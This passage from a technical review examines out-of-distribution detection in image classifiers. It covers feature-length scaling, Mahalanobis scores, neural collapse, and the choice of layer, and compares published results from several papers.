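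Even so, the models misclassified about a third of the OoD images as familiar on average, and the best model misclassified 17.7%. Much of the difference between models comes from pre-training. With unit-length features, for example, ConvNeXt-B misclassified 44.6% without pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet and 24.3% with it. Müller and Hein did not train constrained versions of these models, so a constraint might have reduced the errors further.

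### Why discarding the length helps

The shared covariance matrix suits classes whose features form Gaussian clusters of similar shape and size. In SwinV2-B, the lengths of the feature vectors vary far more than they would in such clusters, both within and between classes.

Suppose the features of class A have a mean of (3, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of class B have a mean of (0, 30) and a standard deviation of 5. If the classes are equally large, the shared standard deviation is about 3.6. An OoD feature at (0, −1) is then only 0.9 shared standard deviations from the mean of A, although it is more than six of A's own standard deviations away. A familiar image of class B with features at (10, 30) is 2.8 shared standard deviations from the mean of B, so the score wrongly ranks it as less familiar than the OoD image. Scaling the features to unit length gives both classes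 a similar spread. The OoD feature is then about 12 standard deviations from the nearest mean, and the familiar one about 2.7.

Müller and Hein found the same pattern in SwinV2-B, where images with short feature vectors were classified as familiar regardless of their content. Lengthening the feature vectors of OoD images improved detection, and shortening them worsened it. This also explains some failures on very simple inputs, such as images of a single colour, which activate the network weakly and so get short feature vectors. In ten of 17 tests with such artificial images, the ordinary score for SwinV2-B misclassified at least 10% of the images as familiar. With unit-length features, it did so in none.

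Two of the three models that did not benefit from scaling were Transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularization. Their feature lengths already matched the Gaussian assumption, so scaling could only remove information.

Scaling features to unit length breaks the lower Lipschitz bound, as SNGP's layer normalization does. It still improves detection, because the Mahalanobis score handles differences in feature length badly.

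### Neural collapse and feature collapse

If training continues after a classifier has labelled every training example correctly, its loss keeps falling. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described how the features change in this phase and called the change neural collapse. The features of each class gather at their mean. The class means become equally distant from their common centre and separated by equal angles, 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten. The weight vectors of the output layer line up with the class means, and the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the input's features.

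Lu and Steinerberger showed in 2020 that, for features and weights of limited size, cross-entropy loss reaches its minimum only when the features within each class coincide and the class means spread out evenly.

In neural collapse, familiar inputs of the same class get the same features. The feature collapse that affects detection occurs when an unfamiliar input gets the same features as a familiar one, and neural collapse does not determine whether this happens. For example, a network that maps every cat in the training set to one point and every dog to another has complete neural collapse. Any distance-based score will easily detect an aeroplane that the network maps far from both points, but no score based on the features can detect one that it maps to the cats' point.

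This network also violates the lower Lipschitz bound, because it gives different cats identical features, so L₁ is zero. Its features are still ideal for detection if it maps aeroplanes away from both points. The bi-Lipschitz condition requires the network to preserve differences between cats as strictly as differences between cats and aeroplanes, but only the latter matter for detection.

Mukhoti and colleagues suggest checking for feature collapse by comparing the feature densities of familiar and OoD inputs. An OoD input with the same features as a familiar one must also have the same density, so if the densities of the two groups do not overlap, no feature collapse has occurred among the inputs tested. Overlap is weaker evidence of collapse, since two points on opposite sides of a cluster can have equal densities but different features.

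Neural collapse could help detection by leaving most feature dimensions free for unfamiliar inputs. Ten evenly spread class means occupy only nine dimensions, so a network with 512 features has 503 left. *NECO* (2023) reports that OoD features become more nearly perpendicular to the familiar ones as training continues, and bases a detection score on this. However, a detector also has to accept new images from the familiar classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18's features can collapse on the CIFAR-10 training set but not on the test set. Familiar test images may then lie well outside the tight clusters of training images.

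### Training with unit-length features

*Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) scales features to unit length during training as well as at test time. This adds one line of code before the output layer of DDU's network and leaves DDU's density score unchanged. With the length fixed, the classifier can separate classes only by direction. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) finds that features trained this way spread more evenly over the sphere and are easier to separate.

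Haas and colleagues tested how the scaling interacts with DDU's own measures by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, with 15 runs for each combination. The table gives the AUROC for detecting SVHN. The second column refers to the leaky ReLU and average pooling that DDU uses to increase sensitivity.

| Spectral normalization | Leaky ReLU and pooling | Mean, ordinary features | Mean, unit length | Lowest run, ordinary features | Lowest run, unit length |
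|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.910 | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.894 |
| No | Yes | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.830 | 0.917 |
| Yes | No | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.884 | 0.903 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.912 | 0.938 | 0.848 | 0.924 |

Unit-length features raised the mean in every row, by 0.011 to 0.055. With ordinary features, spectral normalization raised the mean by 0.013 and 0.023, but these gains could be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.035 for the network with all of DDU's measures. With unit-length features, spectral normalization changed the mean by only 0.002 and −0.006. The highest mean came from networks without spectral normalization. Leaky ReLU and pooling lowered the mean with ordinary features and raised it with unit-length ones.

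The short training favours unit-length features, because the ordinary networks had not finished learning. Their accuracy was between 89.8% and 91.7%, compared with about 92.7% for the networks with unit-length features. Training the ordinary networks for DDU's usual 350 passes makes the comparison fairer. The ordinary ResNet-18 then detected SVHN with a mean AUROC of 0.915, still below the 0.938 that unit-length features reached after 60 passes. The ordinary ResNet-50 did better than the unit-length version trained for 100 passes on SVHN (0.955 against 0.945) but worse on CIFAR-100 (0.871 against 0.894). Unit-length features more consistently reduced the variation between runs. For example, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 on SVHN fell from 0.026 to 0.007.

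Haas and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to neural collapse. Their measure of variation within classes, which is lower when collapse is stronger, was between 2.0 and 2.7 with ordinary features and between 0.15 and 0.17 with unit-length ones. But the two unit-length versions with the strongest collapse had the lowest mean AUROCs in that group. The differences within that group are small, and scaling also changes the features in other ways, so the table alone can't show that collapse caused the gain.

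They therefore tested neural collapse more directly. They took ordinary networks trained for 50 passes and replaced the cross-entropy loss with one made up of the collapse measures. The mean AUROC rose by 0.038 within two passes, compared with 0.008 for networks that continued with cross-entropy. After about five passes, however, nearly all the networks began to get worse.

The published version of the paper, *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examines this decline by counting the SVHN images among the 10,000 inputs that look most familiar. The count rose by more than 500 within 20 passes of training on the collapse measures. It rose by only 54 when Haas and colleagues instead trained a unit-length network with cross-entropy for 90 passes too long. They conclude that OoD features eventually merge into the class clusters. This is plausible,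 but they inferred it from the rising count and the shrinking clusters and did not measure where the OoD features moved.

Their next paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023), says that the connection to neural collapse in the earlier work "is not clear". It keeps the unit-length training but uses the length of each feature vector before scaling as the score, with short vectors counting as unfamiliar. Because scaling z does not change the loss, the gradient with respect to z is perpendicular to z. A step δ in that direction gives

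‖z + δ‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖δ‖²,

so training tends to lengthen the features of the images it sees. Haas and colleagues expect similar images to have long features too. With a ResNet-18 trained for 60 passes, this score detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.974 and CIFAR-100 with 0.887, better than the density had done. Length is thus a useful signal in these networks, although it misled the Mahalanobis score in SwinV2-B.

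A nearest-neighbour score with a ResNet-18 trained by contrastive learning achieved a reported 0.995 on SVHN, higher than the 0.979 that DDU reached with a larger network and spectral normalization.

Scaling elsewhere in the network can also do harm. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) examines a method that normalizes the logits rather than the features during training. Under this method, the features barely vary in many directions, and the features of OoD images gather near the origin. The paper adds a loss term based on feature distance to counter this.

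### Choosing an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, fit the uncertainty head to an earlier layer without changing the trained network. Each layer in a feed-forward chain computes its output from the previous one, so two inputs with identical features at one layer have identical features at every later layer. Moving to an earlier layer can therefore separate inputs that a later layer maps to the same features, and it cannot merge inputs that the later layer keeps distinct.

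Early layers, however, separate the classes poorly. To balance the two needs, Jimenez and Katzfuss compute two numbers for each layer. The first is the share of the variation in the features that lies within classes,

r = tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_T),

where Σ_W is the covariance around the class means, Σ_T is the covariance around the overall mean and tr adds up the variances. The second is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each validation image to the nearest class mean. They choose the layer with the highest accuracy among those with r above 0.2. If r is very close to 0.2, they combine the layers on either side of the drop.

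Jimenez and Katzfuss treat the layer as collapsed when r is below 0.2. For two equally common classes centred at −1 and 1 on a line, r is 0.2 when the standard deviation within each class is 0.5.

The chosen layer usually has far too many outputs for a covariance matrix to be practical. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the matrix would have 131,072 rows. A probabilistic skip connection therefore compresses the layer's outputs by keeping their main directions of variation, then uses the compressed features to fit DDU's density for OoD detection and a Bayesian linear classifier for predictions.

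A high r does not guarantee sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs. In the two-feature example from the DUQ paper, the extractor f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ gives class means of about ±0.8 and a within-class variance of 0.36. The total variance is 1, so r is 0.36, well above the cutoff, and the nearest mean almost always gives the right label. The rule would accept this extractor even though it discards x₂.

Jimenez and Katzfuss also measured how spectral normalization affects the layers of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Without it, r fell below 0.2 some way before the end of the network, but with it r stayed above 0.2 until the final classification layer, so the features that a distance-based head normally uses had not collapsed. Spectral normalization also gave lower nearest-mean accuracy at all but the last two layers, which they interpret as the constraint making the network use more of its depth. The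 unconstrained network had earlier layers with both high r and high accuracy, so choosing one of those layers can replace the constraint in this respect.

The detection test used Dirty-MNIST, the DDU paper's mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, with FashionMNIST as the OoD data. These are the results for the density score, along with the AUROC for using predictive entropy to tell ambiguous digits from clear ones.

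| Network | Detecting clothing | Detecting ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The first row is the control missing from the DDU paper. A ResNet-18 without spectral normalization already detects the clothing almost perfectly, so DDU's success on this task did not depend on the constraint. That near-perfect score also leaves too little room for improvement to show whether the earlier layer helps in a ResNet. The earlier layer did improve detection with VGG-16, which has no skip connections and which DDU's constraint could not protect.

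Jimenez and Katzfuss measured accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet. The calibration error was 0.023 for the plain network, 0.022 with spectral normalization and 0.005 with the skip connection, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. They did not try the Bayesian classifier on the final features, so it could explain much of the improvement in calibration.

They say their method matches or exceeds existing single-pass methods in uncertainty estimation and OoD detection. The experiments support this only for DDU's density on one easy detection task. They note in their code that SNGP's head could replace DDU's, but they did not run SNGP.

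### Whether neural collapse helps detection

Haas and colleagues encourage neural collapse, while Jimenez and Katzfuss look for layers where it has not yet happened. Both use DDU's density, so the choice of score cannot explain the disagreement. However, Haas and colleagues always use the final features and vary the training, while Jimenez and Katzfuss vary the layer within a trained network. The two groups also share no detection test, since one used photographs and the other used images of digits and clothing.

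Their measures of collapse differ too. Haas and colleagues use

v = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C,

where Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, Σ_B⁺ its pseudoinverse and C the number of classes. This counts variation within classes only in the directions that separate the class means, whereas r counts it in all directions. For ten evenly spread classes, r is at least 10v/(10v + 9).

The ordinary ResNet-18 networks that Haas and colleagues trained for 60 passes had v of about 2 or more, which puts r at 0.69 or higher. By the cutoff of Jimenez and Katzfuss, these networks had not collapsed. With unit-length features, v was about 0.16, so r could be as low as 0.15, but the same v would give an r of 0.91 if the features varied equally in all 512 directions. Without the original features, we can't tell which side of the cutoff the networks with unit-length features are on.

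The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Tightening loose clusters makes OoD features easier to distinguish up to a point, but tightening them further can pull OoD features toward the clusters. Haas and colleagues saw both effects in the same networks when they trained on the collapse measures. Jimenez and Katzfuss followed DDU's training schedule, which runs for hundreds of passes, so their final layers may already have been past the point where tightening helps.

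Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, also compared layers but concluded that neural collapse helps detection. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and found that VGG-17 layers with stronger collapse detected OoD images better, with a correlation of 0.77 between their collapse measure and the detection error. Layers with weaker collapse were better for learning new classes. Their detection score comes from the logits, not from feature distances, and favors layers that classify confidently. Deeper layers tend to be both more confident and more collapsed, so depth could produce the correlation.

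Their comparison of whole networks is less clear. They added a fixed block at the end of a small image Transformer to strengthen collapse, and a loss to weaken it earlier in the network. The share of OoD images that passed as familiar fell from 90.2% to 83.2%, yet the final features were slightly less collapsed than in the plain network. Pan and Cao (2026), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, found that batch normalization, suitable weight decay and a lower training loss are all associated with stronger collapse. Each of these can also affect detection in other ways, so a correlation between collapse and detection is weak evidence that one causes the other.

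Later papers cite Haas and colleagues for opposite conclusions. Harun and colleagues say that scaling features to unit length induces neural collapse and so improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) says that features close to neural collapse harm detection and that scaling partly corrects this. The measurements by Haas and colleagues contradict this account of scaling, because unit-length features made neural collapse more than ten times stronger by the measure v. Detection got worse when training continued for too long, especially when the loss directly rewarded collapse.
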